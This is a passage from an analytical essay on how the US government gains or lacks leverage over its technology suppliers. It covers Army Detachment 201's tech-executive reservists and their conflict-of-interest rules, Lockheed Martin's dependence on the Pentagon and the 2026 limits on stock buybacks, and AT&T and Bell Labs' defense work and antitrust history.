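The phrase "particular matter" is harder to apply. Under federal ethics regulations, it excludes broad policy choices that affect a large and diverse group. If Sankar recommended a Palantir program for choosing targets, he would plainly be advising on a matter that affects his employer. If he recommended that every Army unit use more AI, the law might not apply, even though Palantir could profit. A plan to buy from a few named kinds of AI company would fall between these two cases, because the rules cover decisions that focus on a small, identifiable class of businesses.

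Army spokesman Orlandon Howard told DefenseScoop that recusal from any matter affecting members' financial interests is "mandatory". Members file confidential financial disclosures and take annual ethics training, and lawyers review each task. Howard added that the law bars members from selecting vendors. Miller said that Sankar could not deal with AI programs at all as a reservist, which would close much of the gap in section 208 for him. It is unclear whether the same limit applies to the others.

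A June 2025 Military.com report, cited by The Next Web, said members would not need to recuse themselves from all Pentagon business. This is consistent with Howard's statement, since the duty to recuse covers only matters that affect their own interests. But someone has to identify those matters, and the Army told the ethics office that its ethics program needed more staff and better technology. It reported that 1,207 people worked on the program in 2025, 983 of them for ten hours a week or less. Lawyers can still watch seven officers fairly closely. Outsiders have less information because the disclosure forms are confidential.

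Recusal also does little about what an executive learns. The Pentagon's ethics regulation applies to reservists when they are on duty or using their military title or authority, according to the DoD Standards of Conduct Office's *Advisory 14-03* (2014), which is nonbinding guidance on an earlier edition of the regulation. Other laws protect secret information at all times. But an executive who has heard generals describe their worst supply problems will remember those problems when planning products, even without disclosing anything.

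### The request for an investigation

On July 1, 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the first four appointments. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, the group warned of "a real risk" that the executives would favor their own companies or use nonpublic government information to help them.

The letter described the executives as overseeing the military's use of AI, which goes beyond any role the Army has announced. It also pointed out that they have a financial interest in the Pentagon adopting AI generally. This point is stronger because section 208 may not cover that kind of interest. The request has had no public outcome. When The Next Web covered the second group a year later, it mentioned the request but no findings.

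The companies had a great deal of defense business at stake. According to the letter, the Pentagon had awarded Palantir and its subsidiaries more than $1 billion. OpenAI received its prototype agreement, worth up to $200 million, on June 16, 2025, three days after Weil took his oath. That August, the Army combined dozens of Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Meta was working with the weapons company Anduril to compete for the Army's next headset for soldiers.

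No public record shows that a member of the detachment was involved in any of these awards. The closeness of the OpenAI dates is weak evidence of involvement, because a competed agreement takes longer than three days to arrange and the CDAO, which signed it, is not part of the Army. Palantir had already been a major Army supplier for years before Sankar joined.

### Advisory boards and government posts

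Technology executives were advising the Pentagon years before some became Army reserve officers in Detachment 201. In 2016 the Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, and chose Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as its first chair. In 2019 the board proposed ethical principles for military AI, including that people should be able to trace how a system works and shut it off. The Pentagon adopted principles based on them the next year. The board could only make recommendations, and the defense secretary made the decisions, but no public record shows advice from Detachment 201 leading as directly to policy.

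Former officials have moved the other way, from government to AI labs. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and sits on its safety and security committee, which can delay the release of a model. He has a formal say over a lab's decisions, whereas Weil had none over the Army's. But Nakasone had left the government, and a director's legal duties are to the organization he helps run. He may well bring the NSA's view of a threat to the board, and OpenAI also benefits from having a director who knows how NSA officials think.

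Such ties offer a company limited protection. In 2025 Anthropic appointed Richard Fontaine, a former State Department and White House official who heads a defense think tank, to the trust that helps choose its board. Less than a year later, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

People from industry have far more authority in full-time government jobs than as reservists giving advice. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, is a former Uber executive. President Trump nominated Michael Obadal, an Anduril employee, as the Army's second-ranking civilian. Such officials can direct money and staff, so the financial interests they keep matter more. But business experience does not necessarily make them sympathetic to other companies, as Anthropic found in those negotiations.

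The Navy is now building a larger version of the Army's unit. *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) describes a plan to match 15 existing reservists who have Silicon Valley jobs with 10 founders and chief executives from outside. About 300 people applied for the 10 places after the Navy advertised them on social media. Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary in charge, said the recruits would get a chance to "go run wild within our systems". He said he wants people who move in and out of government while keeping their "private sector baseline".

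### Knudsen, Sarnoff and the dollar-a-year men

"There's plenty of precedent for this," Butler said of the first commissions, adding that the country used to do it in wartime and was now doing it before a war. The best-known case is William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, who went to Washington in 1940 to organize arms production for one dollar a year. He resigned from the company and worked for the government full time. In January 1942 Franklin Roosevelt made him a lieutenant general, and he spent most of the war visiting factories and using his authority to clear obstacles to production.

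David Sarnoff, the president of the Radio Corporation of America, is a closer match. He had held a reserve commission since the 1920s and kept his company post when the Army called him up. In 1944 he organized radio communications for the Normandy landings on General Eisenhower's staff, and by the end of the year he was a brigadier general. But he had months to work on one urgent task in his own field, while Detachment 201's members have only a few weeks a year. The recusal rules also steer them away from the work in which their companies have the most at stake.

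Hundreds of other executives became "dollar-a-year men". The government paid them a token sum because the law restricted it from accepting free labor, and many continued to draw their company salaries. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating the war effort, attacked the practice in early 1942. His committee worried mainly that the men would naturally see problems as their companies did, and less that they were corrupt. Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, answered that he needed their expertise and could not get it at government pay, and Truman let him keep them.

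Truman's objection applies to Detachment 201 even if every member obeys section 208. A software executive may sincerely think that the Army's problems need more software. Shannon French, a military ethicist, made a similar point to USA Today, saying the appointments owed less to military needs than to "the tremendous AI hype" that the executives' own companies had produced. Case Western Reserve University carried her remarks in *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield*. Nelson's answer also applies, because the Army cannot match technology salaries and has few people who have built systems for billions of users.

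The wartime cases are poor evidence that commissioning executives gives a government control of their companies. Washington controlled General Motors' production mainly by stopping the manufacture of civilian cars and placing enormous military orders, neither of which required making Knudsen a general.

### Which side gains

No company is known to have changed a decision because the Army commissioned one of its executives. One would expect such a case if the commissions gave the government influence over the companies. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to defense agencies that November, both before the Army commissioned any of the executives. When OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard in February 2026, published accounts did not describe Weil as taking part in the talks. The Army's authority to give Sankar orders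 while he is on duty does not let it direct Palantir through him.

There is somewhat more evidence of influence in the other direction, from the companies to the Army. One company's executive helped choose the first advisers, and the Army credits those advisers with influencing its factory investments and its strategies for autonomous systems, which affect what it will buy for years. This influence depends on whether officers with no stake in the companies find the advice convincing. It is also easy to exaggerate. If all seven advisers served only the minimum, the Army would get 784 hours of advice a year, well under half of one full-time job. OpenAI's contract lets its engineers work alongside military commands, and they could easily spend more time there than that.

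Much of the unit's value is therefore probably symbolic. The Army held both swearing-in ceremonies around its birthday celebrations and publicized them. Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit* treats the commissions as a sign that the industry's attitude to military work has softened. The symbolism can still have practical effects, such as encouraging engineers to apply to the Navy or signaling to a company's employees that their leaders will not welcome a protest. But it gives officials little leverage, because if the Army ended an executive's commission, the company would lose some contact with senior officers but could keep selling to them.

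## Precedent: defense prime contractors

General Motors went back to selling cars after the Second World War. A modern prime contractor, which contracts directly with the government for a whole system and manages the subcontractors, has much less civilian business to fall back on. According to Lockheed Martin's *Form 10-K*, its yearly filing for investors, the company made 72 percent of its 2025 sales to the US government, including 63 percent to the Pentagon. The F-35 fighter accounted for 27 percent of the company's sales.

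### One buyer, then one seller

Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. The seller has no other customer, so the buyer has great influence over what the seller charges and, with weapons, over what it makes. Private customers don't buy stealth fighters. Allied governments do, but Lockheed needs the US government's permission to export to them, and it makes many of those sales through the US government. The US government therefore controls Lockheed's access to other buyers, a power few customers have over a supplier.

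Several companies may compete to develop a fighter, but once the Pentagon has chosen a design, only the winner can build it, leaving one buyer and one seller. The price then depends on bargaining, within limits set by the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. Much defense buying works this way. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the Pentagon awarded about half of its contract dollars competitively in fiscal 2020. For major weapons and equipment, the usual share was only 15 to 40 percent, partly because the Pentagon kept extending contracts that companies had originally won in competition.

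### Control over costs and plants

Since no market sets the price of a submarine, the government and the contractor usually base it on what the submarine costs to build. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds an agreed profit. Suppose the estimate is $100 million and the fee is $8 million. If the work costs $120 million, the government pays $128 million, and the contractor still earns $8 million. Federal law caps such fees at 10 percent of the estimated cost, or 15 percent for research and development. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor bears the overrun, though officials often negotiate that price from cost estimates too.

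When the government pays a company according to its costs, it has to examine closely how the company operates. Lockheed Martin must certify its cost data in some negotiations and follow accounting rules that differ from those for ordinary businesses. Regulations define which costs it may charge. Officials review and approve its systems for accounting, estimating, purchasing, handling materials, managing property and tracking the progress of large programs. They also negotiate its profit under guidelines that account for technical difficulty, financial risk and the company's investment in its own facilities.

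In return, the company can build substantially all of its environmental costs, including cleanups at old sites, into the prices it charges. If the government ends a contract for its own convenience, it generally repays the company's costs so far, plus profit on them. The government often provides the factory as well. Lockheed, for example, assembles the F-35 in an Air Force-owned plant in Fort Worth, Texas. This saves the company a large investment, but it could hardly use the plant to serve another customer.

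The government has some powers over Lockheed that would be very unusual in a commercial contract. Lockheed often starts work before it and the government have agreed on a price, and if they never agree, the government can set one. Lockheed must then do the work at that price unless it wins an appeal. The government can also let competitors use inventions that Lockheed developed with public money.

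### Weidenbaum's hypothesis and Galbraith's remedy

By the late 1960s some economists doubted that such companies were still private in any useful sense. Murray Weidenbaum, a former company economist at Boeing, proposed what he called a convergence hypothesis in *Arms and the American economy* (Weidenbaum, 1968). He argued that long, close dealings with the Pentagon were making its main suppliers resemble public agencies, while the Pentagon took over decisions that managers normally make. It chose the companies' products, supplied much of their capital and regulated their internal operations. Weidenbaum worried that they would lose the initiative and appetite for risk that had made private suppliers attractive in the first place.

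In a 1969 New York Times article, the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the big defense firms were really public firms and that the government should nationalize them. *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry*, by Stanton, summarizes his view that contractors who called themselves private made a mockery of free enterprise. According to Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder*, Galbraith proposed that once a firm passed a certain level of dependence on government business, the government would buy out its shareholders by giving them US bonds for their stock.

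*Time* saw some logic in this, because a public owner could keep skilled teams together when orders were scarce, but noted that few Americans liked the idea of taking over private corporations. Other critics challenged the theory behind the proposal, Galbraith's view that specialists and managers in giant firms planned production and shielded it from the market. *Searching for the New Industrial State* tested whether industries whose firms fitted that description were unusually stable, and on one measure found no relationship in thirteen of eighteen comparisons. Those tests covered industry in general, so they are weak evidence about a company whose only large customer is the Pentagon. *JK Galbraith and getting the wrong answers to all the right questions* (2021), from the defense-buying blog Acquisition Talk, objects to his belief that only large corporations had enough capital to build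 advanced technology, and the rise of SpaceX supports that objection.

Public ownership of the prime contractors might not have achieved much. If the Pentagon already chose the products and audited the costs, a change of owner would mainly have moved the profits and the risk of loss to the Treasury. It would not have removed political pressure, since members of Congress defend government shipyards and depots in their districts as firmly as they defend private factories.

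Weidenbaum's hypothesis was also somewhat overstated. Contractors still decided how much to pay their shareholders and executives, and whether to propose a merger. Government officials sometimes influenced those decisions but did not routinely make them.

### The Lockheed rescue of 1971

In 1971 Lockheed, then one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers, came close to bankruptcy. It had lost heavily on the C-5 military transport. It was also developing a civilian airliner, the TriStar, and the plane's engine maker, Rolls-Royce, collapsed that February. The Nixon administration asked Congress to guarantee up to $250 million in bank loans. The House approved the guarantee by three votes and the Senate by one.

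The government guaranteed Lockheed's loans partly because the company was too important a defense contractor to fail, but the guarantee was mainly for its airliner. A bankrupt Lockheed could probably have kept building missiles under court supervision. Congress may have worried more about losing tens of thousands of jobs than about any gap in the country's defenses.

Banks would not lend to Lockheed without a federal guarantee, which gave the government a say over payouts to the company's shareholders. By law, Lockheed could pay no dividend on its common stock while it owed money on the guaranteed loans. A board that included the Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve oversaw the arrangement. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government earned more in fees than the program cost.

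### From 51 contractors to five

The government's next large intervention left it with fewer suppliers. In 1993, with the Cold War over, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told leading executives at a Pentagon dinner that the budget could no longer support all their companies. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper". Perry did not order anyone to merge, but the Pentagon later helped pay for restructuring. Martin Marietta and Lockheed merged in 1995.

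The Department of Defense says the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon (now RTX), General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. It also lists the number of American contractors for ten kinds of weapon, including these.

| Weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
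| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The dinner probably hastened a process that falling budgets would have caused anyway. The Department of Defense cites a 2018 study in which defense mergers averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year while spending was falling, and $4.5 billion a year during the nine years of growth after the September 11 attacks. Companies that lost the bidding for one of the rare new programs also often left the market, because they could not afford to keep a design team idle until the next one.

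In Emerson's terms, the Pentagon had removed its own alternatives by encouraging its suppliers to consolidate. Studies have not found a strong link between consolidation and higher program prices, but the Department of Defense thinks consolidation weakens suppliers' incentive to innovate and leaves the military exposed if one of them fails.

The government kept the power to stop further mergers. It sued to block Lockheed's purchase of Northrop Grumman in 1998, and the companies gave up. Lockheed also dropped its bid for the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake*. The antitrust agencies decide whether to sue, but the Pentagon advises them. A contractor therefore needs the goodwill of the Pentagon, its main customer,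 to make acquisitions as well as sales.

### Programs that are hard to cancel

The government is the only buyer in a defense monopsony, but different parts of it can disagree about what to buy. In 1989 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, because it cost too much. The Marine Corps wanted it, and its builders, Bell and Boeing, had suppliers in many states. Congress funded it year after year over Cheney's objections, and the Marines still fly it.

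The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Harvey Sapolsky described the same politics on a larger scale in *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry* (1999). They argued that the mergers of the 1990s combined companies but closed few production lines, because members of Congress protected the jobs. On this account, a contractor's strength comes less from bargaining with the Pentagon than from its ability to appeal to Congress, which funds the Pentagon.

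That strength has limits. In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ended production of Lockheed's F-22 fighter despite the company's many suppliers and congressional allies. A veto threat from President Obama helped him do it. Congress also protects equipment that no contractor is building. *FY27 NDAA Advances with New A-10 Oversight* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that lawmakers backed new restrictions on retiring the A-10 attack aircraft, which went out of production in 1984.

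The Pentagon sometimes sees no alternative to continuing a program that is over budget. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires it to notify Congress when a program goes well over budget and then to cancel, restructure or recertify it. The watchdog group POGO (2026) calls the law poorly enforced. By 2024 the estimated cost of Sentinel, a new nuclear missile, had risen by 81 percent to about $141 billion. The Pentagon certified the program as essential and continued it. Northrop Grumman had been the only bidder, so canceling would have meant starting again or going without the new missile.

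### The January 2026 order on payouts and pay

President Trump sought to restrict decisions that contractors had kept for themselves. In his order *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (Federal Register, 2026), he accused large contractors of rewarding shareholders while delivering weapons late. He declared in the preamble that "effective immediately" they may not pay dividends or buy back stock until they can produce a superior product on time and on budget. When a company buys back its own stock, the price of the remaining shares tends to rise.

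The operative sections were narrower than the preamble. They required Hegseth to identify suppliers of critical equipment that had paid out money to shareholders while underperforming, investing too little, giving government work too low a priority or producing too slowly. He had to do this within 30 days and continuously after that. Each supplier would receive a notice and, where the law allowed, 15 days to submit a board-approved recovery plan. If the plan fell short, Hegseth could use the Defense Production Act or remedies in the company's contracts.

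For future contracts and renewals, the order went further. Within 60 days Hegseth was to take steps to have them include these terms:

| Subject | Term in future contracts |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | No buybacks or distributions while the contractor is underperforming, investing too little or producing too slowly |
| Executives' incentive pay | Linked to on-time delivery and higher output, and not to short-term measures such as free cash flow |
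| Executives' base salaries | Hegseth may cap them at current levels, adjusted for inflation, if he finds that the contractor has fallen short |

Officials were also to consider whether to stop helping a failing contractor win foreign sales. The chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, was to consider denying such companies the protection of a rule that shields buybacks from charges of market manipulation. Without that protection, buybacks would still be legal but easier to challenge in court, according to *New executive order requires limits on stock buy backs* by the law firm Akin Gump.

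A president probably cannot forbid a company to pay a lawful dividend by order alone, and this order applies only "consistent with applicable law". Its firmest basis is consent, since a company that signs a contract with the new clause has agreed to the limit. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the order neither defines its key terms nor sets any metrics. Hegseth decides what counts as underperformance, so a board cannot be sure in advance that a dividend is safe, and that uncertainty may restrain payouts as much as a formal finding would.

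Lockheed, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics spent 36 percent less on dividends and buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to an analysis by the staffs of Senators Mike Lee and Elizabeth Warren, who want to write the order into law. KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies* reports the analysis, along with increased capital spending at many of the big contractors.

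The order is a likely cause, but one quarter is a short period and the companies had another reason to save cash. Lockheed Martin's *2025 Annual Report* describes seven-year agreements with the Pentagon, reached in 2026, to triple production of PAC-3 MSE missile interceptors and quadruple production of THAAD interceptors. A company with such agreements would want to build factories even without the order.

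The same report partly supports the complaint behind the order. In 2025, Lockheed Martin paid dividends of $13.35 a share, or roughly $3.1 billion, and spent $1.65 billion on capital investment. Over two years, its dividend per share rose 10 percent while its capital spending fell slightly.

CBS News' *Trump expected to meet with defense contractors Wednesday amid Iran peace talks* (2026) reports that by June the administration was pushing contractors harder to put production ahead of shareholders. But the Pentagon had to limit this pressure because it needed the same companies to refill its munitions stocks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that the year's military operations exposed an "insufficient depth" of munitions.

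Congress had not decided whether to make the limits permanent. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version in June (Jamison, 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*), and it became Section 815 of the Senate's defense bill. Pat Toomey, a former Republican senator, was still arguing against it in mid-November in *The defense bill provision that would leave our warfighters less safe* (2026). He thinks it would hurt competition and the military as well as shareholders.

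In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the section would apply to any company with a Pentagon procurement contract. The Chamber says that companies buy back stock with money left over after research and investment, and that the restriction could force some to leave the defense market to meet their duties to shareholders.

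### Who could leave

The Chamber's warning is believable for a software company with a small defense business, but much less so for Lockheed. If Lockheed gave up Pentagon work, it would lose nearly two-thirds of its sales and probably many of its foreign sales too, since allies buy much the same weapons and Washington must approve the exports. The Pentagon has power over such a company mainly because it is almost the only buyer.

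A defense contractor's assets tie it to the Pentagon. A line that assembles stealth fighters cannot build airliners without an enormous refit. Engineers with security clearances and accountants trained in federal cost rules are also less useful for serving other customers. These investments also protect the contractor by keeping rivals out. The Heritage Foundation notes that a yard able to build submarines costs billions of dollars and that newcomers face very high compliance costs. The Pentagon can therefore impose strict terms on a shipbuilder but can't easily replace it.

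Contractors without a civilian market remain dependent on the government. Lockheed's TriStar airliner could have reduced that dependence, but the company sold too few and ended production in the 1980s. SpaceX, by contrast, launched commercial satellites while it was breaking into a military launch business that Boeing and Lockheed had shared, and it now sells internet service to the public. AI labs earn most of their revenue from commercial customers, so in this respect they are closer to SpaceX than to Lockheed.

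## Precedent: Bell Labs and AT&T

AT&T also earned most of its money from private customers, and for half a century it did some of the military's most demanding engineering. It was a regulated monopoly whose operating companies and long-distance lines carried most of the country's telephone calls. Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs) designed the equipment, and AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric made it. Regulators set telephone rates to cover the system's costs and a fair return, so subscribers paid for much of the research, including the work that produced the transistor in 1947.

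AT&T could therefore have managed without defense contracts, but it needed permission to remain a monopoly, which only the federal government could grant.

### From radar to missiles

During the Second World War, Bell Labs took on roughly a thousand military projects, and at the peak about three-quarters of its work was for the armed forces. It designed radars, as well as machines called gun directors that calculated where to aim antiaircraft guns. In 1945 the Army asked it how a guided missile might shoot down bombers. This led to Nike Ajax, a missile the Army began deploying around American cities in 1954. Western Electric also built much of the DEW Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic.

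The research contracts were small for a company of AT&T's size. In 1956, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting described AT&T as a $14 billion company. According to Bell Laboratories' *History of ABM Development*, the Army paid $1.65 million for an 18-month study of future air defenses that began in 1955, and later added $1.8 million. The study led to a 1957 contract for Nike-Zeus, a system to shoot down ballistic missiles, with about $12 million for research and development in the first year. Manufacturing contracts were worth more, but they did not make AT&T dependent on the Pentagon the way Lockheed is.

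The military had fewer alternatives. In the mid-1950s the Army and the Air Force were competing for the job of missile defense, and both hired Bell Labs to study it. Each service then presented the same Bell design to senior Pentagon committees, a situation Bell Labs recalled as "somewhat embarrassing".

### Sandia, without profit or fee

In 1949 the government asked AT&T to run Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque that turned nuclear explosives into weapons soldiers could use. The University of California managed Sandia but thought an academic institution should not make ordnance in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, wanted an industrial manager and chose AT&T's Bell System. At the AEC's suggestion, Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, on May 13 that the company had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service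 in the national interest".

The letter was a request with no legal order behind it, but Truman's Justice Department had sued to break up AT&T four months earlier. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988) describes how Wilson raised the suit when officials visited him at home on Memorial Day. The government was praising the combination of Western Electric and Bell Labs while asking a court to end it, and Wilson wanted an assurance that nobody would use the Sandia contract against AT&T.

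Wilson received limited assurance about the antitrust suit. Justice Department officials told the AEC that they saw no antitrust objection to hiring AT&T. Wilson also noted that the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, had "only inferentially indicated" that the department did not plan to press the suit. Wilson accepted the contract on July 1.

Furman doubts that AT&T's main motive was to gain an advantage in the lawsuit, and points to its long record of public service. But Furman's history is Sandia's own, written while AT&T still ran the laboratory, and the documents in it show that Wilson repeatedly brought up the suit. They also show that AT&T was reluctant. It already had a heavy load of defense work, and Sandia Lab News (1974) concluded from the papers of the time that the Bell System was "not entirely enthusiastic".

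AT&T was able to refuse much of what the government wanted in the negotiations. Wilson insisted on taking no profit or fee, partly because the public had called DuPont a merchant of death for profiting from munitions. General James McCormack of the AEC wanted to pay a fee so that the commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". He lost, so the government could not put pressure on AT&T by withholding its profit, as an ordinary customer could. AT&T also rejected a detailed clause on costs in favor of a promise to follow "good industrial practice". The government agreed to reimburse almost all costs and to pay for accidents, even those caused by the contractor's negligence.

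The government also kept control by owning the buildings, setting the security rules and deciding who could patent Sandia's inventions. Western Electric had to make its own patents available to the government free of charge for Sandia's nuclear weapons work. The company that AT&T created to run the laboratory had $1,000 in capital, which it put into savings bonds.

AT&T supplied Sandia mainly with managers. When it took over running Sandia in November 1949, 14 of the laboratory's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System. In 1987, 13 of 8,200 did, though every president of the laboratory up to then had come from Bell. AT&T could have left when the first contract ended at the close of 1953, but it ran Sandia for nearly 44 years in all, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *About Sandia*.

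### The suit of 1949 and the decree of 1956

The Justice Department accused AT&T and Western Electric of monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which would be split into three companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone who applied. AT&T asked to postpone the case. Furman reports that the department refused but did little with it until 1951. During the Korean War, the Pentagon also asked for a delay.

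The Eisenhower administration inherited the suit in 1953, along with more than a hundred other antitrust cases that it wanted to clear. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* describes private meetings that year in which Justice Department officials suggested they could leave Western Electric with AT&T if they got something that let them save face. Over the following months, Pentagon officials lobbied the head of the antitrust division to dismiss the case. AT&T had persuaded them that a breakup would damage its ability to meet urgent defense needs. By then AT&T was building missiles and running Sandia, and it was about to join SAGE, a computerized air defense network.

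The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms they had negotiated. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable royalty. It also had to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications.

The Pentagon probably helped AT&T get a better settlement from an administration that already wanted to settle, but it is hard to say how much. A federal judge later wrote that the settlement rested "at least partly" on defense considerations. But if the account of the private meetings is right, officials were willing to let AT&T keep Western Electric before the Pentagon's campaign had got very far.

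The decree also tied AT&T more closely to the government by limiting Western Electric to making equipment for the Bell System and federal agencies. AT&T, which had invented the transistor, could therefore build computers into missile defenses but not sell them to businesses.

### What free patents did for other inventors

The patent terms affected companies that had no part in the case. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) examined whether other inventors built more on Bell's patents once they were free to license. They matched each Bell patent with similar patents from other companies that the decree did not affect, because patenting in fields such as electronics might have grown after 1956 anyway. If later inventors began to use the Bell patents more than the matched ones, the free licenses were the likely reason.

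Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues measured use by counting citations, the references in new patents to earlier inventions. In the working-paper version (2017), they estimated that follow-on innovation rose by 17 percent, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. The gain lasted only outside telecommunications.

A small electronics company could use a free Bell patent and sell the resulting product to anyone. A maker of telephone switches could use the patents too, but its biggest potential customer, the Bell System, still bought from Western Electric. Keeping AT&T whole, as the Pentagon wanted, therefore limited the licenses' effect in the telephone industry.

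Citations show that an inventor drew on earlier work, but not how valuable the new invention was. AT&T had also licensed its patents, including those on the transistor, fairly freely before 1956, and History of Computer Communications questions whether the decree changed its behavior. The study suggests that the price still mattered, at least for companies that could not easily afford a royalty or had no patents to trade.

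### Leaving missile defense

Bell Labs worked on missile defense for 20 years, with several thousand people on the project at its peak. Officials sometimes had to court the company. In December 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara invited the Bell System's top executives to Washington to ask for help holding down the cost of a missile defense system. President Nixon approved a version called Safeguard in 1969, mainly to protect American Minuteman missile silos.

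By early 1970 Bell wanted to leave Safeguard, and it exchanged letters with the Army about finishing the second phase and then withdrawing gradually. It first said that the remaining work was mostly routine engineering and that the public disliked the program. In April, two senior Bell executives gave White House staff a more serious reason. Kissinger (1970) told Nixon in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard* that the executives believed the system would meet its specifications but do very little for the country's defense, because a few Soviet missiles could knock out its radars and simple decoys could defeat much of its protection against a Chinese attack.

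Kissinger doubted that this was the real reason. His aide Laurence Lynn called the argument "highly self-serving" because it blamed everyone except Bell. Nixon guessed, in a note on the memo, that the company was worried about its scientists and its public image (Burr 2000, *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*). These suspicions may be right, but the technical criticism was sound. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi 2010) shows that the president's science advisers and people in the Army's missile defense agency had similar doubts. One Army analysis estimated that the first phase would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack.

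Bell's opinion alarmed the White House because Bell was building the system. Lynn warned that if the company's lack of confidence became known, it "would seal the fate of the program". He also expected that the management would be hard to move elsewhere. Bell could have used this leverage to stop Safeguard, but it kept its criticism private and went on working.

A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union and later U.S. decisions reduced the Safeguard missile defense system to one site, in North Dakota. Bell finished the site, and the Army declared it fully operational on September 28, 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down, and it left service in February 1976. The Army had already assigned the design of its next missile defense system to McDonnell Douglas.

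Bell withdrew when it had proposed to, after completing its contract, and no known record shows officials threatening it for wanting to leave. In 2026, Amodei also cited doubts about reliability and offered an orderly handover. But he argued his case publicly and was refusing to allow a use of the product, while Bell built what the government had ordered.

### Why the Pentagon lost in 1981

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again. The trial was under way when Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, and his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, pressed for the case to be dropped. The Pentagon's study of the proposed breakup argued that the armed forces needed one company to plan and run the national telephone network, above all in an emergency. The Pentagon was less concerned with weapons than it had been during the earlier suit.

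The judge, Harold Greene, held a hearing on how the Pentagon had produced that study. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (Greene, 1981), he found that the Pentagon had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical sections. AT&T employees had attended at least three meetings, supplied a "box full" of materials and reviewed the draft. Nobody at the responsible Pentagon agency had the skill to check the data. The agency's general counsel testified that no federal agency had understood the network before AT&T explained it for this study.

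Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Pentagon had sincerely held its view since at least 1956, but he gave it less weight than he would have given independent work. He did not blame AT&T for answering the Pentagon's questions, but he criticized Pentagon staff for helping the defendant in a case brought by their own government. The military depended on AT&T too heavily to make a credible case for it. Khlaaf raised a similar objection to relying on the AI labs' own risk forecasts.

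| | Suit of 1949 | Suit of 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's concern | Weapons work by Western Electric and Bell Labs | A single manager for the telephone network |
| How the case ended | Private talks before any trial | Settlement during the trial |
| What AT&T gave up | Free use of its patents, and most other lines of business | Its 22 local telephone companies |
| What AT&T kept | The whole Bell System | Long distance, Western Electric and Bell Labs |

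Much else had changed since 1956. William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, had firm views on competition and took personal charge of the case. His two superiors had recused themselves because of conflicts of interest, so he answered to the White House, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Only the president could easily have overruled him, and Reagan did not. Competitors such as MCI were now selling long-distance service, which made it harder to argue that only a monopoly could provide it. With Safeguard finished, the Pentagon no longer needed Western Electric to build its missile defenses.

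AT&T's own interests had shifted too. As The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup* explained, the company agreed in January 1982 to give up its local companies, about two-thirds of its assets, in return for permission to enter businesses such as computers. The settlement modified the 1956 decree, whose limits had become expensive for AT&T as computing grew. The Pentagon was defending an arrangement that AT&T was ready to give up. The Pentagon did get a partial concession, a requirement that the separated local companies maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies.

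### What dependence bought each side

The government got skilled managers for Sandia at cost, and missile systems that few other companies could have designed, largely by asking AT&T for them. AT&T's need for official goodwill probably made it more willing to agree, especially in 1949, but the contracts gave officials little power over the rest of its business. Antitrust law led to the decisions that changed AT&T most, on its patents, its markets and finally its structure.

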